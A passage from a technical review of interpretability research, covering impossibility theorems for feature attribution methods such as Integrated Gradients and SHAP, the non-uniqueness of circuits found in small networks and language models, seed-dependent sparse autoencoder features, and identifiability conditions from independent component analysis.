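Jia and colleagues derive these numbers using the version of Friedman's theorem that Lundstrom and colleagues had refuted, but the table doesn't depend on that version. Jia and colleagues' definitions also require a model's output to be between 0 and 1, and $x_1 - x_2$ can fall outside that range. The model $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(s(x_1) - s(x_2))$, where $s$ is the sigmoid, stays within the range and produces the same reversal.

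Any three of the four conditions are compatible, because for each condition there is a method that fails only that one. The plain gradient, $(1, -1)$ in this example, uses no baseline and fails only completeness. Integrated Gradients fails only baseline invariance. Of the two equal-division rules that Casajus used to test Shapley's conditions, one fails only dummy and the other only additivity.

Baseline invariance seems the best condition to give up. Even for $x_1 - x_2$, which is simple and fully known, the ranking of the features depends on the baseline. Between $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ the first feature doesn't change, so it can't account for any of the change in output. Jia and colleagues defend the condition on the grounds that black, white and grey images are equally sensible baselines for a photograph. This is a problem for anyone who picks one arbitrarily, and the theorem shows that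 a better formula won't solve it.

They propose to stop dividing credit and to give sound explanations instead. They define a sound explanation as a set of values inside a system that people can understand and that together determine the output. For a network that predicts pancreatic cancer from health records, they cut the inputs from 5,427 features to 83. The network's accuracy at ranking patients by risk fell only from 0.834 to 0.826, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians can be sure that the network uses nothing outside a list they can read, although the list doesn't show how much each item mattered for a particular patient. Sound explanations aren't unique either, since the complete list of inputs always qualifies.

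### Contribution and sensitivity

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into regions, and within each the output is $w \cdot x + b$ for some weights $w$ and constant $b$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that an attribution should therefore depend only on the region's $w$ and $b$, and so be the same throughout the region. They call this weak dependence, and the plain gradient satisfies it.

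Completeness, as defined at the start, rules out an attribution that is constant within a region. Its sum would also be constant there, but the output varies unless all the weights are zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove the conflict for a looser kind of completeness, which requires only that some formula recover the output from the attribution and the input. With $D$ features, describing the linear function in a region takes $D + 1$ numbers ($D$ weights and one constant), but an attribution has only $D$. Two different linear functions must then share an attribution, and no formula can recover both from it. The argument also needs attributions to vary continuously with the weights, because otherwise one can pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.

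Their example of the conflict has a jump in it, but a continuous function gives the same numbers:

$$F = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1).$$

When both features exceed 1, this equals $3x_1 + x_2$, so the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives:

| Input | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
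| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| $(2, 2)$ | 4 | 4 |
| $(4, 4)$ | 10 | 6 |

Srinivas and Fleuret find it counter-intuitive that $x_1$ doesn't rank first in every row. It doesn't because $F$ has a slope of 3 in $x_2$ until $x_2$ reaches 1, and the credit for $x_2$ still includes the increase over that range. The Shapley value gives the same table, since $F$ is a sum of one-feature terms. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, $x_2$ contributed more to the rise from the baseline, but a small further change in $x_1$ would change $F$ more, so a reader would be wrong only if they mistook contribution for sensitivity.

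Srinivas and Fleuret's solution, full-gradients, gives scores to the network's bias terms as well. For a ReLU network with biases $b_k$,

$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial b_k}.$$

In the example, when both features exceed 1, the slopes are 3 and 1, and the biases inside the two ReLUs have scores of $-2$ and 2. These four numbers are the same throughout the region. Multiplying each slope by its feature and adding the bias scores gives the output, which at $(4, 4)$ is $12 + 4 - 2 + 2 = 16$.

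Giving scores to the biases sacrifices implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Both $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ compute the smaller of $x$ and 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the biases must account for the whole output of 1. In the first network it goes to the bias outside the ReLU, and in the second it goes to the bias inside. To draw a picture, Srinivas and Fleuret also have to merge all the scores into a single map, and they accept that such a map can't satisfy both conditions.

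Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, keep ordinary attributions and restrict the baseline instead. They state that completeness and weak dependence both hold if the baseline lies in the same linear region as the input. Each feature's credit is then its weight times its difference from the baseline, $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, as in a linear model. In their example the weights are 4 and 1 and the baseline is $(3, 3)$. The credits are $(-6, -1.5)$ for the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4, 1)$ for the input $(4, 4)$, and both pairs have the same 4 to 1 ratio as the weights.

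But the credits differ within the region, so weak dependence in Srinivas and Fleuret's sense still fails. Even the ratio between the credits holds only when both features move equally far. At $(4, 8)$ the credits are 4 and 5, so $x_2$ ranks first. Dividing each credit by the distance its feature moved recovers the weights, but those weights are just the gradient. The restriction therefore removes the main reason for using a path, which was to include the network's behaviour beyond the input's immediate surroundings.

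In practice, Akhtar and Jalwana search for an image that differs from the photograph by some minimum amount at every pixel but produces nearly the same network output. Similar outputs make a shared region more plausible but don't guarantee one. They also leave almost no change in output to divide among the pixels, so under completeness the credits must sum to nearly zero.

On ImageNet photographs, the method raised the insertion score minus the deletion score from 0.371 to 0.531 for ResNet50. The method reached only 0.381 with the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients, so the new baseline accounts for most of the gain. As with other tests of this kind, the result depends partly on what replaces the missing pixels.

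### Whether credits need a fixed total

Both proposals try to preserve completeness, but some researchers would rather drop it. In the comments on Apollo Research's post on Integrated Gradients, one reader wrote that completeness "doesn't seem like a property we need/want" and that no sensible method achieves it. A defender of the post replied that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised and that unbounded scores hardly count as attributions, but wasn't very confident and invited counterarguments.

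The obvious alternative is ablation, which resets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Two functions show what each side has in mind. At the input $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, $x_1 x_2$ needs both features, while for $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ either one is enough:

| Function | Fall without $x_1$ | Fall without $x_2$ | Integrated Gradients and Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
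| $x_1 x_2$ | 1 | 1 | $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 0 | $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ |

The falls add up to 2 and 0, although the output changed by 1 in both cases. Each fall is still an exact answer to a clear question. The complete methods give both functions the same attribution, so they don't show whether a feature is indispensable or has a backup, which supports the critic. But someone who saw only the zeros in the second row might conclude that neither feature mattered, even though removing both would lower the output from 1 to 0. A complete attribution prevents that mistake because its values must add up to 1.

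Completeness does less for normalisation than its defender suggests. It fixes the sum of the credits but doesn't limit the size of any one of them. In the toy example from the first section, it allowed credits of $(100, -94)$ for a change of 6. Bounding each credit requires a further condition. If the output never falls on the way from baseline to input, non-decreasing positivity is enough, because it makes every credit non-negative and so none can exceed their fixed sum.

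One could also ask for more than completeness. Akhtar and Jalwana evaluate their method with Sensitivity-N, a test that compares the total credit of any group of features with the fall in output when the whole group is set to zero. For some functions, a perfect match is mathematically impossible. With $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, setting either feature or both to zero lowers the output by 1, so each feature would need a credit of 1, and the two credits would also need to total 1. Akhtar and Jalwana instead say that no method is expected to match perfectly "due to practical reasons".

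When features interact, one number per feature can't predict the effect of every possible removal. Ablation scores correctly predict the effect of removing any single feature, while scores that satisfy completeness correctly predict the effect of removing all the features together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the rule for what the scores add up to as one of five choices that define an attribution, alongside the reference, path, value function and perturbation distribution. It recommends reporting such choices.

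The discussion also considered speed. Ablation is faster than Integrated Gradients for measuring a single interaction, because it needs only one run of the network. To measure every interaction between two layers of $d$ features, ablation takes about $d^2$ runs, while Integrated Gradients takes $d$ times the number of steps along the path. With 1,000 features and 50 steps, ablation takes a million runs and Integrated Gradients takes 50,000, each of which also needs a backward pass. This difference might decide which method a researcher uses, but it doesn't show which method's numbers are right.

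### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her credit score. Take a model with income as its only feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two possibilities:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness gives income a credit of 1 in each. But $g$ peaks at $x = 0.75$ and then declines, so its slope at the input is $-1$, while the slope of $f$ is 1. More income would therefore help her under $f$ but hurt her under $g$.

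The problem remains when the models have other features. If we add the same function of those features to both models, then dummy, completeness and linearity keep their attributions equal. Adding conditions to completeness wouldn't help either, because every method that satisfies completeness gives 1 to both $f$ and $g$.

Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell the two models apart, so she answers "more income helps" with the same probability $p$ for both. She is right with probability $p$ when the model is $f$ and $1 - p$ when it is $g$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

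*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) generalises this. Consider a yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour near an input, and a rule for answering it from the attribution. Call the rule's lowest chance of being right, over all models for which the answer is yes, its sensitivity, and the corresponding chance for models where the answer is no its specificity. For a complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and a moderately rich class of models, the theorem states that for such questions

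$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Guessing already achieves 1. A class is rich enough, roughly, if it contains models that, like $g$, bend near the input and compensate for it elsewhere, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

The theorem concerns the worst case over every model in the class, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead people about the networks that companies train. For a linear model, attributions answer this question correctly, since the credit divided by the distance moved is the slope. But a user who has only an attribution can't tell whether her network resembles $f$ or $g$ near her input.

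The gradient can distinguish them, and the paper identifies questions on which the gradient succeeds and Integrated Gradients and SHAP fail. This reverses a common argument for the path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred them partly because a gradient can be zero at the input even though the feature was responsible for the output. That is a good reason to prefer them for questions about a feature's contribution, but not for questions about what a small change to the feature would do.

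### Putting the question to the network

The constructive advice in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. If the applicant asks whether 10% more income would raise her score, one extra run answers her. If she asks whether any rise of up to 10% could lower it, the lender can try rises at random. When a share $q$ of the possible rises would lower the score, the chance that $n$ random tries all miss them is

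$$(1 - q)^n.$$

For $q = 5\%$, 59 tries give a better than 95% chance of finding at least one harmful rise. That number is within the usual range for Integrated Gradients and doesn't grow with the number of features. For $q = 0.1\%$, the same chance requires about 3,000 tries, and no number of tries can rule out an even rarer harmful rise.

The paper compared attributions with the measured effects of perturbing inputs on eight datasets. It concluded that, once the task is well defined, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. Bordt and colleagues gave outside examiners similar advice. Following it requires access to the model, which an applicant rarely has, and someone still has to choose which changes to try. Raising income alone can also produce unrealistic inputs, as replacing features independently does.

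### Unique but uninformative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make a more sweeping criticism in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask how much an explanation adds to what someone already knew. They start with all the functions in some class that give the observed prediction, then keep those that would also give the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the original set. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

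They note that gradient and SHAP explanations are always unique, but prove that gradients are uninformative about the class of differentiable functions, and SHAP explanations about the class of decision trees. For example, $x$ and $x - 50(x - 1)^2$ have the same value and slope at $x = 1$, but at $x = 1.1$ the first equals 1.1 and the second 0.6. The slope at one point therefore doesn't limit how much the function can change a short distance away.

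Assumptions about the function can supply that limit. If the developer guarantees that the slope never changes by more than 1 per unit of $x$, a slope of 1 implies that raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the output by at least $0.1 - 0.005 = 0.095$. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when the functions have small enough slopes and curvature, and that SHAP becomes informative when the trees are shallow enough. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input rather than at a single point.

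Without such additions, they say, one can't deduce any tangible information from current local explanations, and they find it hard to imagine that these explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. This goes further than their definition supports. They call an explanation non-trivial but not informative if it excludes functions but the remaining set can fit noise just as well, and such an explanation can exclude many functions. The gradient excludes $g$ and keeps $f$, which is all the applicant needed for a small enough change in income. Their results are a good reason not to infer more than that from the gradient.

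### Tests with known answers

Measuring how often attributions are wrong for trained networks requires cases where researchers know the truth independently. In 2022 Khakzar and colleagues used the network itself to generate features with a chosen effect on the output, including features with no effect, and checked whether attribution methods treated them accordingly. This method allows researchers to test conditions such as dummy experimentally.

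Such a test needs a definition of "no effect". In $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, adding $x_2$ changes nothing once $x_1$ is present, but Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both attribute one half to $x_2$. A nonzero attribution is a mistake only if the feature has no effect in any combination with the others.

Another approach is to generate the data from a known equation, but a network trained on the data may have learned something other than that equation. There may also be no right answer, since two features with equal effects have no correct order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that SHAP's ranking of two correlated features flipped about half the time when their true effects were equal.

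Srinivas and Fleuret use a test called remove and retrain, which deletes the most highly credited pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on the result. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the attribution is supposed to be. Retraining avoids showing a network images unlike those it has learned from, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 their method reduced accuracy the most. But they acknowledge that the new network may rely on cues that the old one ignored, including the positions of the missing pixels. The test therefore measures how useful the deleted pixels were to a different network.

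A perfect test that was too slow to run on every case could still be used to check attribution methods. Srinivas and Fleuret overlook this when they also doubt that a perfect test would be much use to such methods, on the grounds that anyone who had one could optimise for it directly instead. A lender might find it too slow to measure the effect of every relevant change for each applicant, but could do it for a few hundred and see how often a faster attribution method gives the same answer. If the two nearly always agree, the lender has a reason to use the attribution method for similar applicants, at least for the question it tested.

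## How many mechanisms fit one small network

Méloux and colleagues found many mechanistic explanations that met the field's own standards for networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. They were testing whether there is a single right explanation at each level of detail, as one might expect because a mechanistic explanation describes the steps a network takes rather than comparing its output with a baseline.

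### Starting from a circuit or from an algorithm

Researchers look for mechanisms in two ways. Some find a circuit first and then work out what it computes, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". Others propose an algorithm first and then look for its variables inside the network ("what-then-where"). A network that one can check by hand shows how each strategy works. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its first hidden layer has three units:

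- $P$ is 1 if only the first input is 1.
- $Q$ is 1 if only the second input is 1.
- $R$ is 1 if both inputs are 1.

Its second layer has two units. $U$ is 1 if any of $P$, $Q$ and $R$ is 1. $V$ is 1 unless $R$ is 1 while $P$ and $Q$ are both 0. The output is 1 if $U$ and $V$ are both 1.

| Input | $P$ | $Q$ | $R$ | $U$ | $V$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
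| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who starts with circuits switches off parts of the network and checks whether the remaining circuit still gives the right outputs. The circuit error measures how far the circuit's outputs are from the network's. Here the whole network and the circuit without $R$ both have zero error. With $R$ fixed at 0, $V$ is always 1 and the output is 1 whenever $P$ or $Q$ is 1. Fixing $R$ at 1 would also leave this network's outputs correct, but in general the result depends on the replacement value, so choosing a baseline is still something of a problem.

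The next step is to interpret the circuit by assigning a logical operation to each unit. Activations are numbers like 0.1 or 2.3, so one also has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1. The second criterion, mapping consistency, is whether the units' activations, read this way, keep matching the values the algorithm computes.

Someone who starts with algorithms might propose that the network computes two variables, whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 only if both conditions hold. The natural places for these variables are $U$ and $V$. To test this, we can run the network on $(0, 0)$ but replace the activation of $U$ with its value on $(1, 1)$. Both $U$ and $V$ are now 1, so the output is 1, even though the network gives 0 on each of the two inputs. Making the same replacement in the algorithm's first variable also gives 1. Interchange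 intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Here it is 100%, because the network's output depends only on $U$ and $V$.

A second algorithm also scores 100%. It computes $P$, which is 1 when only the first input is 1, and $Q$, which is 1 when only the second is, and outputs 1 if either variable is 1. If a swap sets $P$ or $Q$ to 1, then $U$, $V$ and the output are all 1. If $P$ and $Q$ are both 0, the output is 0 whatever $R$ is, because $R = 0$ makes $U$ zero and $R = 1$ makes $V$ zero. So two different algorithms pass the causal test perfectly in the same network, each in a different layer.

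### The counts

Méloux and colleagues trained networks of about this size on logical functions such as XOR and exhaustively enumerated the candidate explanations. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, 85 circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, which makes about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 mappings that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy and were minimal, meaning that they used no more of the network than they needed.

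Wider networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on more functions at once lowered the count, presumably because fewer units were free to vary. But neither this nor longer training nor added noise eliminated the problem of multiple explanations. A network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had 3,209 valid circuits.

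*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, varies how small networks learn logical tasks and counts the equivalent circuits. Larger hidden layers again produced many more. Methods that push a network to use fewer connections correlated only weakly with uniqueness, so making a network sparser does not reliably produce a single circuit. The complexity of the task predicted uniqueness much better. As the task became simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but with more and more redundant circuits around it. This makes it harder to treat the number of circuits as the number of mechanisms.

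*Which Circuit is it?*, a series of posts, examines which evidence can separate a handful of good candidate circuits in a toy network. Comparing their outputs with the network's was not enough, even on inputs far outside the training data. The fourth part, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, finds that counterfactual tests separate the candidates better than observation or intervention alone. These tests also expose a new ambiguity, since two circuits may contain the same units but keep different connections between them.

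### What the counts leave out, and which explanations conflict

The figure of 159 is an undercount, since it covers only two algorithms and only minimal mappings. Other algorithms also compute XOR, and each one that passed the test would add to the total. The figure for circuits also depends on what counts as an interpretation, and a vocabulary richer than logical operations would allow more interpretations.

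In another sense, the explanations disagree less than one would expect from their number. If a network has 20 connections that make no difference to its output, singly or together, one can keep or drop each of them. This gives $2^{20}$ circuits, more than a million, all with the same working parts. Similarly, reading a unit's high activation as 0 instead of 1 can change its logical operation from "both" to "not both", but this only relabels the result. Six hidden units allow 64 such relabellings, so some of the 535.8 interpretations per circuit may be relabellings of one another.

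The example network also shows that two explanations may both be true even though they propose different algorithms. By the standard of Méloux and colleagues, the explanation in terms of $P$ and $Q$ is incompatible with the one in terms of $U$ and $V$, because they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour. I think this standard is too strict here, because the network computes $P$, $Q$ and $R$ and then uses them to compute $U$ and $V$. Each explanation describes one stage and leaves out the other, so they contradict each other only if both are meant to be complete.

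There is a real conflict elsewhere in the example. In the circuit without $R$, the unit $V$ is always 1 and has no effect. In the intact network, copying $V$ from a run on $(1, 1)$ into a run on $(0, 1)$ changes the output from 1 to 0. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the smaller circuit that $V$ has no effect in the network, even though the circuit has zero error. Explanations conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention, as the single-node circuits in the first section do.

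This doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that passed the strictest test in common use, and someone who had found only one of them would have had no sign that the others existed. Anyone who wants more than prediction and control therefore needs stricter conditions.

### Circuits in language models

One objection is that a network with six hidden units is unrepresentative. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) stress in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that the earlier study used simple tasks and defined a circuit differently from how people define it for language models. We also can't use the trends in small networks to predict how many explanations to expect in language models. Language models are vastly wider, which should mean more explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which should mean fewer.

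Chen and colleagues therefore searched GPT-2, an early language model, for circuits that perform the same task with as few connections in common as possible. The task is to complete sentences like "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Their method finds one circuit, then searches again with a penalty for reusing its connections. It sets everything outside the circuit to zero. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two. In 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

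Other search methods also gave unstable results. One returned a different circuit when Chen and colleagues replaced the names in the sentences, even though swapping names should not affect how the model solves the task.

They conclude that the model has many distinct mechanisms for one task, but some of their results suggest a shared one. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits achieved more than 90% accuracy by themselves, although the circuits averaged over 900 connections each. Each circuit could therefore lose most of its connections and keep most of its performance, and two circuits made up mostly of optional connections will have little in common. Even so, the overlap of 96 is about twice what two random selections of the same sizes would share.

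Removing the first circuit from the model gives a similar result. The remaining model has 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, yet its accuracy is 46%, slightly worse than guessing. If the two circuits were independent ways of doing the task, the second would probably still do it. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is turned off.

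Chen and colleagues reduced the shared part to a chain of three connections that is right 86.7% of the time on its own. They argue that none of the three is indispensable, because removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy above 99%. But removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When they barred the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though it still found accurate circuits for each of the two sentence patterns separately. So the evidence against a single circuit is strong, but the evidence against a common core depends on whether the two patterns count as one task.

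Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different do different things. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and a task of copying a word that followed the same sequence earlier in the text. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control, and ran three searches for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words were larger than circuits for common words and contained different connections. Researchers would usually conclude from such differences that the model handles rare words by a separate mechanism.

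The circuits were interchangeable. Connections found only with one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, so the differences came partly from the search. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained six small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the models used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference. However, the tests only examined connections between whole components, so the bands could still differ at a finer level.

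They also found that a common way of evaluating circuits hides all this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, not only the connections the search chose. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so a circuit can look complete because of connections that are not part of it.

### Neurons that can each change the answer

Other evidence comes from changing a model's answer by overwriting a few neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to his uncle, Scar. For 28 of 32 questions across three small models, overwriting 12 selected neurons with their activations from a question about the first step made the model prefer that step's answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). Overwriting 12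 random neurons never did this.

Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Often a few neurons were enough to flip the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it. Yavuz found this more often when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin between its scores for the two answers. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

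Two separate subsets of neurons can each flip the answer even if the model uses only one mechanism. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and addition alone can produce such subsets. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons can flip the answer, so two separate groups of five can each do it. If the margin starts at 4, it takes nine neurons, and 12 neurons can't form two separate groups of nine, though the model's mechanism may be the same in both cases.

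Yavuz also shows how much the replacement value matters. In a different task, about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This would normally be good evidence that the 12 neurons carry the answer. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing, because the neurons were nearly constant across questions. The model relied on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

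How much circuits vary also depends on the size of their units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits across individual examples and across tasks in five language models. Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples, but circuits for unrelated tasks used largely the same components. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied across examples of that task. A researcher can therefore get a more stable answer by using larger units, but will learn less about the task.

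Researchers had given several accounts of how networks learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* finds that these networks reach the same algorithm and the same geometry across architectures, random seeds and training settings. This suggests that apparently different mechanisms can turn out to be the same when researchers describe the shape of a whole set of activations rather than individual features. However, the paper compares different networks, so it does not show that each has only one valid explanation.

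### Features that depend on the random seed

Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers describe mechanisms in terms of learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. Some researchers hope these lists contain the features a model really uses.

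Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Because the order of the features is arbitrary, they paired features from two autoencoders so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its partner pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction), both in the part of the autoencoder that detects the feature and in the part that writes it back.

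For Pythia with 160 million weights and a list of about 32,000 features, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 131,000 features. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Features found by only one autoencoder were harder to interpret on average, but some had very clear meanings, so a single training run misses features a researcher would want to know about.

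The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Shorter lists and longer training increased the overlap. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the feature activations, was more stable than the newer type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 with the older type and shorter lists.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the lack of uniqueness to the loss not being convex, so the argument from strict convexity in the section on optimisation doesn't apply. For example, two orderings of the same list of features have equal losses, but averaging them blends unrelated features and gives a worse result. Paulo and Belrose's pairing of features removes differences of order, so the remaining disagreement must come from training runs that settled on different solutions.

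Some of these solutions may still describe the same thing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. They did not reappear individually, but together they occupied regions of activation space that reappeared across seeds.

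Four dimensions are enough to see how this can happen. One autoencoder might use the four coordinate axes as its features, and another might use

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, 1, -1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, -1, 1).$$

Every feature in one list has a cosine similarity of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ or $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ with every feature in the other, so none would count as shared, even though both lists cover exactly the same space. A researcher who gave each feature a meaning would name different things depending on the list, so the difference is more than a relabelling, but it is less serious than finding different information in the model. An explanation built from stable features seems fairly safe, while one that relies on an unstable feature should probably be about the region that feature belongs to.

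### Maps that fit any algorithm

The results so far depend on restricting where in the network a variable can be. In the XOR example, each variable was a single unit. Newer methods allow a variable to be spread over a whole layer. They use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some coordinates between two runs, converts them back into activations, and lets the network continue. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require the map to be linear.

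Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, and given five assumptions, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, so the test excludes none of them. The two most important assumptions are that each input produces a different activation vector in every layer and that every output is reachable from every layer.

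Each vector then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the values any algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, the map can return a vector that makes the network give whatever output the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map contains a lookup table. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network solves the task, and that it has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

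The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on the same kind of sentence-completion task as in GPT-2. Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. These models had not learned to use the order of the names, so the computation must have come from the map rather than the model.

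Some findings from linear maps also disappeared when the maps were non-linear. With linear maps, a small network that compares two pairs of inputs seemed to represent the comparisons clearly in its early layers but not in its third. Non-linear maps gave near-perfect accuracy in every layer, so the test no longer showed where the comparisons took place.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires complete information about the network and its activations. In practice, every kind of map they tried failed on one algorithm, which copies part of the input and then does everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, though they attribute this to a map that was too small. The experiments with random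 weights are harder to dismiss, because those maps were learned and scored well on examples not used in training.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether language models store variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained language model, although there are cases in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are not linear. If so, a linear map can miss a real variable, but a more flexible map can find one that isn't there. In the largest Pythia model they tested, which has 410 million weights, linear maps aligned almost perfectly only once training was complete. An eight-layer non-linear map did so from the start of training, about 3,000 steps before the model began to learn the task.

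## Conditions that could make a mechanistic explanation unique

If the alignment map is unrestricted, any algorithm can match a network, so singling out one mechanism requires added conditions. Mathematicians have solved similar problems in independent component analysis, sparse coding and automata theory, where many hidden structures fit the same data but only one also meets the right condition.

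### Three problems with one answer

Independent component analysis separates mixed signals, such as the voices of two speakers that two microphones have both picked up. The recordings are $x = As$, where $s$ lists the sources and the mixing matrix $A$ is invertible but unknown. Suppose the sources are independent and each follows a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Then the rotated pair

$$u = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

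is also independent and standard normal, so it explains the recordings equally well, and so does every other rotation.

Now suppose that each source is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The rotated signals are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because $w$ is 0 whenever $u$ is not. Requiring independence therefore excludes the rotation. Pierre Comon proved more generally in 1994 that if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the recordings determine them up to order and scale.

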